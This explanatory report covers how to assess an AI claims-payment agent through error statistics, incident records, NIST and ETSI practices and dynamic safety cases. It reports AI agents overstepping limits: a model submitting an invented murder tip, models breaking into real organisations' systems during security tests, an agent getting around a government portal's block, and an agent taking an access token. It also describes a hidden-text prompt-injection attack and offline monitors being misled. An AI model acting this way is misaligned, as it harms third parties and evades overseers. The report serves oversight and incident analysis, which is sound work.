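Errors often share a cause. If the agent misreads the layout that one chain of garages uses, it may get every estimate from that chain wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists other reasons why failures cluster, such as a first failure that corrupts the software's internal state. Clustering makes a clean run weaker evidence, because there are fewer separate occasions on which an error could appear. If λ is the chance that one wrong payment is followed by another, the insurer needs about 3/((1 − λ)*p*) clean payments. When errors come in runs of ten on average, λ is 0.9, and the insurer needs 3 million clean payments, or 600 days.

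A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), examines what happens when an assessor is slightly unsure that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao gave a 5% probability to the possibility that failures cluster, and used a target from a nuclear safety system. As clean tests accumulated, worst-case confidence in the system rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A very long clean run starts to look suspicious because the tests might be too easy or the checker might be missing failures. This is the most pessimistic result consistent with the assessor's beliefs, and it doesn't apply if the assessor can rule out clustering. The insurer therefore has good reason to plant some known errors and see whether the clerks find them.

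Adding a second agent to check the first doesn't remove the problem, because both may fail on the same payments. If each independently misjudged one payment in 1,000, both would misjudge the same payment only once in a million, but if they always failed together, that would happen once in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that agents running on the same underlying model can also fail together.

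Attackers violate the assumption most, because they choose which estimates to send and when. A criminal might submit honest estimates for two months, wait for the insurer to raise the agent's payment limit, and then use the hidden-text trick 50 times in an afternoon. The record of 60 clean days would be accurate, but it would be almost no help in predicting that afternoon. The insurer needs a separate claim about resistance to attack, supported by tests in which people try to break the agent.

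The mix of cases can also change. Suppose hail damage made up 1% of the estimates during the 60 clean days. The agent handled only 3,000 hail claims, so the clean record shows only that its error rate on hail is below about one in 1,000. If a storm raises hail claims to two thirds of all estimates, the overall error rate could rise to about 67 in 100,000 without contradicting that record.

None of this shows up in the calculation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates of agents' capabilities hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

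### The trouble with checking every day

An ordinary significance test raises an alarm when a result would have had less than a 5% chance if nothing were wrong. That 5% applies to a single test planned in advance. Suppose the agent's error rate is steady at one in 100,000, which the insurer would accept. Each day then has a 4.9% chance of at least one wrong payment, so raising an alarm on every day with a wrong payment amounts to running a 5% test daily. The chance of at least one false alarm is 78% over 30 days and 95% over 60.

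Repeated checks can also make a bad agent look good. Suppose the insurer plans a 60-day run, finds an error, extends the run to 95 days, finds another and extends it to 126. Each of these run lengths, taken alone, has a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true rate is one in 100,000. With three chances to pass, the agent's total probability of passing is about 9.4%. If the insurer kept extending the run indefinitely, an agent with exactly that rate would almost certainly pass.

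Sequential methods allow for repeated checking. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) develop sequences of intervals that remain valid however long the insurer watches. Each ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate on its own day, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain it. The insurer can look every day and stop whenever it likes.

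A simple version for the claims agent is a running score that starts at 1. Each correct payment multiplies the score by about 1.000009, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of one in a million, divided by its probability at one in 100,000. The insurer accepts the supplier's claim if the score reaches 20. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the agent is good. If the true error rate is one in 100,000, the bets are fair and the gambler has $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is higher, the bets lose money on average, and the chance is still at most 1 in 20.

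| Wrong payments found | Days with a fixed plan | Days with the running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 67 |
| 1 | 95 | 118 |
| 2 | 126 | 169 |

The test takes the extra days because it lets the insurer check the score at any time. The running score is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Howard and colleagues generalise. To get a confidence sequence, the insurer would keep a similar score for every possible error rate and discard a rate once its score reached 20.

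Tests of this kind can also be used when errors are clustered. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses one to certify groups of agents without assuming that their failures are independent. The test requires an assumption only about the average chance of failure on the next task, given everything that has happened so far. For the insurer, a score of 20 would then be evidence that the error rate was below one in 100,000 at least part of the time, though it could have been higher on some days.

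## What do incident records add, and what do they miss?

Every wrong payment counts the same in the running score, whether the agent overpaid an honest garage by $80 or sent $1,900 to a thief. An incident record keeps these details. An incident is an event in which the agent caused harm or broke a limit, and a near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident. For example, a fraudulent payment is a near miss if the bank returns it because the receiving account happens to be closed.

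Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real say it is unclear what counts as a near miss in cybersecurity. They sort near misses by whether a person or a system intervened, and whether the intervention was active or passive. A closed account would presumably be a passive intervention by a system, and the insurer could hardly rely on it next time.

### What a usable record contains

In July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

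The table sets out the case as a record, based on that article and two others, The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| Field | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|
| Occurred | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. |
| Detected | 28 September, by Anthropic |
| Affected party told | 7 October |
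| Agent and model | An automated web test running Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Permissions held | Could use web pages; instructions barred logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions |
| Affected party | Philadelphia Police Department |
| Cause | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and the model seems to have been inventing example content |
| Repair | Anthropic ended the test process and added a validation step for future tests |
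| Proof that the repair works | Would need many new runs on pages with forms, with no unwanted submission |

An incident record needs separate dates for the event, its discovery and the report to show whether a firm was slow to notice the event or to report it. Its version entry should cover the agent's prompt, tools and memory as well as the model.

Permissions belong in the record because the same event can point to different faults. If the claims agent wrongly pays $1,900 when its limit is $2,000, the agent made a mistake. If its limit was $500, the bank's limit check also failed and needs repair. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises firms to catalogue an agent's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.

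Firms don't yet record incidents in the same way. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants recommended common formats for documenting them. According to the workshop report, incidents are also hard to reproduce because AI systems' responses vary.

### Causes change and repairs need proof

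The first explanation of an incident may be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment.

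In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and changed its view. It now concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The company conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements. A firm that had recorded "misconfigured network" as the cause in July, closed the port and ended its inquiry would have fixed the network but not the models' behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

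Showing that a model's behaviour has been fixed takes repeated tests. One of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, and the July report cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. Anthropic later re-ran the model from various points in the incident, and it kept attacking in most of those runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but not enough to call the problem fixed.

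If the insurer fixes the hidden-text weakness and replays the criminal's PDF once, an agent that still falls for the trick 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing. Its chance of passing ten replays in a row is less than 3%. By the zero-failure bound, the insurer would need about 300 replays without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. The insurer should also vary the wording and placement of the hidden text, because criminals will vary them too.

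### How an incident can refute a claim that the average supports

Suppose the claims agent has made a million payments in 200 days and the clerks, who checked them all, found three wrong ones. Under the same assumptions as before, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.8 in 100,000, so the evidence supports the supplier's claim. But the records of the three errors show that all three payments went to the same account and all three estimates contained hidden white text.

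The claim about the average still stands. But the insurer also let the agent pay people because the supplier claimed that the agent would not obey instructions hidden in an estimate. The first of the three wrong payments refutes that claim, since, as Zhao points out, one well-documented exception can be enough. The records also suggest that the next 50 wrong payments could happen in one afternoon, which a count of three would not show.

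Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found break-ins in six, so more than 99.99% of the runs had no known break-in. But the testers had assumed that the environment had no internet access. That assumption covered the whole setup, so one run was enough to refute it.

An incident can also reveal a fault outside the agent. All of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, a firm called Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an OpenAI incident involving Irregular as closely resembling Anthropic's. If each laboratory had recorded only its own model's behaviour, the shared supplier would have been easy to miss.

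### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during agent training and evaluation. The document's title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains.

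They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review. They "can also apply" to firms that deploy agents. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA, particularly had in mind agents that have not yet been deployed and that run with reduced safeguards.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the claims agent could in principle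 cause a control incident.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies treat an action prompted by an injection attack as instructed, so the definition excludes it. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) had proposed in *AI Incident Management* that attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, be separated from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Security teams already have procedures for attacks, so the new definition covers agents that depart from their task without an attacker's help.

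The definition leaves out most of what matters to the insurer, though. A payment caused by hidden text would not count, because an attacker instructed it. An ordinary misreading that led to a $300 overpayment probably wouldn't count either, because the agent stayed within its limits. Both are wrong payments under the supplier's claim. Early in an investigation, nobody may know whether the agent was under attack, so the insurer should record every wrong payment and categorize it later.

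The practices are more directly useful for restarting an agent. Before doing so, an organisation should rebuild the agent from verified copies of its model, code and tool settings, and either patch or report the vulnerabilities it exploited. The organisation should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and then document the decision and the remaining risk. Senior leaders must be satisfied with that risk.

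Anthropic's September assessment included a test of its monitors on real incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in those incidents. The offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated as true the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic might not have found this weakness if it had tested its monitors only on invented cases. The key practices recommend having people verify the main facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family.

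The agencies ask organisations to tell anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. They also ask organisations to meet their legal reporting duties, which a later section covers, and to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the National Security Agency. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

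### What about the victims?

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the NIST document neglects the people agents harm. By the co-founder's count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating the agent that affected it, but the document's practices address the organisations that run the tests.

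The second half of the objection is that, for agents already in use, the practices omit identity, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. They name four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. The bank sees the account that the claims agent uses to log in and order payments, but never the agent's model or harness. The bank's log of that account is a record the agent can't write, and a document that left out identity would be of limited help to the bank.

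The author sells security services to such firms, but the objection is fairly sound given the document's stated audience. The practices do call for laboratories to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders, but they mostly leave what a victim should do next to other guidance. NIST plans to fill some of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes proposed guidance on incidents with autonomous agents, and a possible new part on misuse and malfunction in NIST's main incident-response guide.

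### What late discovery does to "no known incidents"

The TechRadar article reports delays of 72 days at Anthropic, 84 at OpenAI and about four months at Google, but these figures measure different things. The 72 days run from the Philadelphia tip to when Anthropic discovered it. The 84 days run from when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website to when the company notified the government.

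That agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. When Australia's Medicare statistics portal blocked its requests, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The dates in a separate TechRadar report, *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, allow a fairer comparison.

| | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
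|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 18 June |
| Event to discovery | 72 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | 9 days | 30 days |
| Event to notice | 81 days | 84 days |

OpenAI noticed sooner than Anthropic but took longer to tell anyone. It attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The Google figure is weaker because it depends on an ambiguous word. According to the opinion article, Google took roughly four months to "confirm" that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, but "confirm" could mean either discover or publicly admit. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report on the Australian case from bzh.life, also dates the Gemini incident to May. The incident was already public when Australia made its announcement in late September,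 so it is plausible that the public learned of it after about four months.

The delay in Australia also continued after OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, and the agency took another five days to alert the country's cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show further delays within the government. A record could usefully include a fourth date, when someone able to act on the notice received it.

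Suppose the bank sees "no known incidents" beside the claims agent's name, and reports of incidents take 81 days to reach the bank, as in Philadelphia. The statement then doesn't cover the agent's most recent 405,000 payments, worth $162 million. If the agent caused an incident on day 30 and every 30 days after that, the bank would first hear of one on day 111, when three had already happened.

Delays in discovering errors can also make the clean runs in the previous section misleading. If wrong payments were discovered only through complaints that arrived 72 days later, the insurer could count 60 days without an error no matter how many wrong payments the agent had made. A clerk's same-day check avoids this problem for errors the clerk can see.

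Whether any incidents are known also depends on how hard anyone has looked. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), until July the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It began a large search only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own, and within two days it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything. In August, the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

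At any time from February to July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident. The insurer could make a more useful statement about the claims agent, such as "no incidents found among payments up to 1 July, after a search of all customer complaints received by 30 September". The bank would then know which payments the statement covers, how long the insurer allowed for problems to surface and where it looked for them.

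Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The TechRadar opinion article says that firms typically keep logs for 90 days, so the logs may be gone before anyone asks for them. On that schedule, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to save their logs, and Australia's cyber security centre, which was notified on day 89, would have had one day left.

### Six runs in 141,006

Most incident reports omit how often the system ran without an incident. Anthropic's July report is a rare exception, but its figures are easy to misquote. It describes three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company. A fourth incident, found in August, added a seventh run from transcripts that the first search had missed, so it shouldn't be included in a rate based on the 141,006 runs.

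Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds to look for more incidents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

| Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

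The last rate looks reassuring mainly because the wider search covered a lot of work where a break-in was unlikely. The first two may be too low for a similar reason. The insurer would want to know how often a model attacked a real system when it had internet access and the exercise led it to that system. If only 1,000 of the runs met those conditions, the rate would be one in 167.

None of these rates applies to deployed agents. The models ran for 10 to 34 hours of active work, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products, on tasks that told them to break into something. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But at least one unintended action this year occurred outside a test. Search Engine Journal describes how a company researcher's agent, during internal use, took an access token from a state agency's dashboard and used it to query a database without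 paying the fee.

### Why public databases can't be read as failure rates

Public databases of incidents from many firms are useful for learning what can go wrong. The insurer might find a kind of fraud there that nobody had tried on its own agent, but it couldn't use the number of entries to compare two suppliers.

Many incidents never enter the records. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a Next Web article citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders knew about one case of misbehaviour for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with another. OpenAI said that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Mitiga co-founder counted more than 80 unauthorised actions, while the laboratories disclosed about 30. The method behind that count is unpublished, so the gap is only a rough indication of how many go undisclosed.

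Other incidents may appear more than once, or under the wrong date. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The monitor files them together under 1 September, with an AI-written summary. Anyone counting entries by month would put a break-in from April in September. If the July news had produced its own entry, that count would include the same break-ins twice.

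Even careful editors have to decide what counts as one incident. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Axios reports that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during UK safety testing. An editor could record the first case as one incident or 15, and the second as one or 19. Giving each event a shared identifier, with separate counts of runs, actions and affected parties, would prevent much of this confusion.

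Matching duplicate reports can help estimate how many errors went unrecorded. Suppose the insurer's clerks find ten wrong payments in a month, customers complain about eight, and four appear on both lists. The clerks found half of the errors that customers reported. If they also found half of all errors, there were about 20, and the two lists together contain 14 of them. This estimate is probably too low, because clerks and customers are likely to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same hidden ones.

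The lack of usage data in incident databases is harder to fix. If one supplier's agents appear in ten entries and another's in two, the first supplier may have worse agents, ten times as many in use, or better monitoring. Calculating incident rates would require figures for how much work the agents did, which only suppliers and operators have.

### Would cutting permissions discourage reports?

If the bank cuts the agent's payment limit whenever the insurer reports an incident, the insurer has a reason not to report incidents. This is a serious objection to any scheme that ties permissions to evidence, because the scheme might discourage the reports it depends on.

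Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers and others about their own mistakes. NASA can't punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days of the event, or of the day they knew or should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received well over a million reports, but that total doesn't show how many people would have reported without these protections.

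The scheme's design supports part of the objection, since the regulator evidently thought that penalties would discourage reporting. But the waiver protects the pilot's licence, and the regulator can still ground an aircraft with a dangerous fault. Restricting an agent's permissions is more like grounding the aircraft than suspending the licence. The bank can lower the payment limit because the agent is unsafe, while promising not to fine the insurer or end its contract for reporting the problem. Grounding an aircraft also costs the airline money, so separating penalties from safety restrictions reduces the pressure to stay silent but doesn't remove it.

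The ten-day limit also matters because it makes the consequences of reporting late worse than those of disclosing. Counting from discovery, Anthropic would have met the limit in the Philadelphia case, where it took nine days, but OpenAI would have missed it in the Medicare case, where it took 30. The Australian prime minister and the Philadelphia police both criticised the delay as well as the act.

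The penalty for concealing an incident should be larger when concealment is less likely to be discovered. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to a lower payment limit, which would cost the insurer $20,000 in extra staff time. If a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $200,000 before reporting has the lower expected cost. At a 50% chance, it must exceed $40,000. The victims in Anthropic's July incidents had detected nothing, which suggests that the chance can be low. Comparing the bank's ledger with the insurer's log catches errors and also makes disclosure more attractive, because it raises the chance that concealment will be discovered.

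Narrower restrictions would help. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a firm that can't establish the scope of an incident may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. If the insurer can show that hidden text works only in PDFs from new garages, the bank can restrict only the payments tied to those PDFs, so the insurer benefits from reporting in detail.

The laboratories provide a little evidence. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of the break-ins and a week before it disclosed them. It later resumed the evaluations under stricter conditions, in effect cutting its own permissions. It still kept searching, and disclosed more cases in September and October. But this was one company under heavy public scrutiny, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that by October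 the White House was requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. An insurer with a problem that journalists weren't asking about might behave differently.

Penalties for concealment don't help with incidents that a firm never looks for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and finding out is expensive. If the bank penalized the insurer for how old each incident was when it was found, the insurer would have good reason not to search old payments at all. It seems better to measure lateness from the date of discovery, and to give a firm less credit for a clean record if it doesn't search for incidents.

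## How do measurements and incidents become one status?

The insurer has payment reviews, attack tests, logs and incident records, which can support different conclusions. After the payments caused by hidden text, the error rate still supports one of the supplier's claims, but the incident records refute another. The bank wants one status for the agent, so somebody must decide how to combine the evidence, preferably before a difficult case arises.

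### From a requirement to a status

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a full procedure. ETSI is a European standards organisation, and it published the document in January as technical specification TS 104 008. The procedure replaces the occasional audit with a repeating cycle of largely automatic checks. For the claims agent, it would work like this:

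1. The supplier lists the requirements that apply, which may come from laws, standards, contracts or its own policies. Where they conflict, law outranks standards and standards outrank internal policies. One requirement might be that the agent pays only for damage the customer's policy covers.
2. It places each requirement under a broad quality, such as accuracy or privacy, and writes down the risk, which here is a wrong payment.
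3. It chooses a metric with a unit, such as wrong payments per 100,000, and decides how often to evaluate it.
4. It sets a threshold, such as one, and justifies it by the agent's intended use.
5. It documents how to take the measurement, what could make it inaccurate and how long to keep the results.
6. Software takes the measurement, compares it with the threshold and produces a report that links each result to its requirement and evidence.
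7. If the results meet the thresholds, the assessor issues a conformity status. If they don't, the assessor revokes or adjusts it. The possible values are compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant.

The cycle runs again on a schedule, whenever the supplier deploys a new model, and after events such as a security anomaly or a sharp change in the incoming data. The next cycle measures the same thing again, so nobody makes a separate visit to check a repair.

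ETSI lists incident reports among the evidence to use once a system is in operation. But step 6 compares numbers with thresholds, so the supplier would first have to turn an incident into a metric, such as "payments made on hidden instructions", with a limit of zero. An unforeseen kind of incident has no metric, so it wouldn't automatically change the status until somebody added one.

### A support assistant that leaks personal data

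ETSI's annex includes a worked example about a fictional firm, ACME, whose assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in the summaries or the logs.

| Step | ACME's entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No personal data in clear text in answers or logs |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data |
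| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A language model that spots names, plus pattern matching for emails and phone numbers |
| Frequency | Weekly, and at every new deployment |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3% |
| Status | "conformant" |

The requirement allows no leaks, but the assistant counts as conforming even though the scanner flagged personal data in three of every 1,000 items. ETSI explains that a limit of zero would be ideal but is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers accepted any rate below 0.5%. However, real leaks can also pass under that limit. ACME could instead have had a person check each flagged item and set a much lower limit for confirmed leaks.

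The 0.3% figure is also hard to interpret without the number of items scanned. If the scanner flagged 3 items out of 1,000, the upper limit on the true rate, calculated as for the claims agent's payments, is nearly 0.8%, which is above the threshold. If it flagged 30 out of 10,000, the upper limit is about 0.4%. The sample report gives neither the count nor an estimate of how many leaks the scanner misses. If the scanner catches fewer than 60% of leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% means a real rate above 0.5%. ETSI requires suppliers to identify such uncertainties and recommends quantifying them, but its sample report doesn't do so.

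In the annex's second example, the system fails. Another invented firm supplies an online shop with sales forecasts, and each day it calculates an index of how far live sales data has drifted from the model's training data. By a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.25 means major drift. The firm set its limit at 0.20, and after three days above the limit the index stood at 0.27. The status became "non-conformant (temporary)", and the report gave the firm eight days to retrain the model. The report doesn't restrict use of the forecasts in the meantime. The shop might end up with some excess stock, but the claims agent would make 40,000 payments in eight days.

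### Who does the assessing?

ETSI describes three paths from a report to a status.

| Path | Who judges the report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The supplier | The supplier records its own status |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | The outside body gives its opinion |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | The body issues or revokes a certificate |

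On every path, the supplier defines the scope, chooses the metrics and thresholds, and runs the measurements. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts those choices only "where applicable". The bank should therefore ask who examined the thresholds and who signed the report.

On the certification path, ETSI imagines a "living certificate", which the certification body's software can renew or revoke by itself as it continuously reads the supplier's evidence. The supplier is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. If the agent's harness never recorded some payments, as happened with tool calls in Dai and colleagues' audit, the certification body could follow every rule and the certificate would still stay valid.

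ETSI leaves most of the hard decisions to whoever applies the specification. It requires a threshold and a frequency for every requirement but doesn't supply any. It has no rule for when one failed requirement makes a system non-compliant and when it makes the system only partially compliant. It also doesn't define what a partially compliant system may still do. Each example in the annex has a single requirement, so the problem of combining several never arises. (ETSI does let one firm's assessment query the status of a component from another supplier, which a later section covers.)

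### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Safety engineers start from a safety case instead of a list of requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

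The insurer's case for letting the agent pay up to $2,000 without a person's approval might rest on three claims:

- Fewer than one payment in 100,000 is wrong.
- The agent doesn't follow instructions hidden in estimates.
- The bank rejects any order above the limit.

The argument is that ordinary mistakes are rare, criminals can't steer the agent, and the bank's limit caps the damage from anything else. ETSI's procedure ties each number to a requirement, but a safety case also records why these claims are enough to support the conclusion and what happens to it if one fails.

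Engineers typically use safety cases to certify a system at design time, but systems usually change in operation (Denney, Menzies and Pai, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2023). *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a safety case that also changes during operation, and illustrated it with an aviation system. In a dynamic safety case, monitoring results lead to changes in the argument. A claim may gain or lose support, or may need new evidence.

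AI systems need this more than most machines. Lee and colleagues note that a language model's provider may update it without notice, so an organisation that builds on the model can't freeze the version it assessed. They applied their templates to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

### Safety performance indicators

Safety performance indicators connect monitoring to the safety case. Each one belongs to a claim in the case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim counts as violated (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires these indicators.

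Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed payments to thieves. Leading indicators are meant to warn of serious harm before it occurs. For example, the insurer could count incoming estimates that contain hidden text, whether or not the agent pays. UL 4600 doesn't allow a firm to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add that an indicator needs an exposure, the period or number of events over which to count. Their simplest method converts the safety target directly into a count, which for the claims agent would be "at most one wrong payment in 100,000". This indicator would be noisy. An agent whose error rate was exactly one in 100,000 would breach the limit, by making two or more wrong payments, about 26% of the time. An agent with twice that error rate would stay within the limit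 about 41% of the time. More generally, Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no breach.

Indicators can also reveal a loss of safety before anyone gets hurt. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which an operator relaxes one precaution after another to save time, and nothing bad happens, so the changes seem harmless. Their example is an aircraft that uses cameras to follow the centreline of a runway while taxiing, with a backup that should switch off the vision system when it loses the line. The numbers are invented for illustration:

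1. In 32 flight tests, the backup fails 8 times, so it works 75% of the time. The estimated chance of the aircraft running off the side of the runway is 1.6 in 100,000.
2. To move aircraft along faster, the operator lets the vision system run longer before switching it off. By the original standard, the backup then fails 4 times in 10 operations. The indicator allowed only 2.
3. Combining the tests and the operations gives 30 successes in 42, or about 71%. With this and an updated estimate of how often the markings are hard to see, the risk rises to 2.4 in 100,000.
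4. The operator then tolerates larger steering errors and triggers emergency braking later. The risk reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original figure, without a single accident.

After step 3, the indicator shows a breach and the risk has risen by 49%, but the official risk category is still "low". A manager who saw only the category would not know anything had changed. The insurer's risk could also rise without a change in category if it raised the monitor's alarm threshold to shorten the clerks' queue, and then let the clerks check large payments after the money had left instead of before.

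### One claim loses support

The three wrong payments in a million, all caused by hidden text, change the insurer's safety case as follows:

| Claim | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one payment in 100,000 is wrong | Payment reviews support it | Three errors in a million still support it |
| The agent doesn't follow hidden instructions | Attack tests before deployment support it | The first confirmed payment refutes it |
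| The bank rejects orders above the limit | Tests at the bank support it | The tests still support it |
| The agent can safely pay up to $2,000 without approval | The three claims above support it | The argument no longer holds |

The insurer changes the agent's status from current to weakened as soon as a clerk confirms the first of these payments. If the supplier then withdraws its assurance while it investigates, the status becomes suspended. The insurer doesn't have to repeat the payment reviews or the tests at the bank, because the incident didn't affect them.

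The supplier can restore the conclusion by fixing the agent and gathering new evidence for the refuted claim, such as 300 varied replays without a failure. Alternatively, the insurer can change the argument so that the claim depends less on how the language model behaves. For example, ordinary software could convert every PDF to an image before the agent reads it, which would make white text on a white page disappear.

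Finding the claims affected by a failed assumption takes longer in a safety case with hundreds of claims. The framework in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) attaches machine-readable labels to claims that depend on evidence from operation. When a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, software can use these labels to find the claims that rest on it, so nobody has to reread the whole argument.

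### Putting a number on confidence

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, applied two principles from the 2015 proposal to a machine-learning system. One is to keep recalculating confidence while the system runs, and the other is to make the argument more formal. Their system detects traffic cones at roadworks in a driving simulator. Each claim carries three numbers that add up to 1. With *r* good results and *s* bad ones, they are:

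belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

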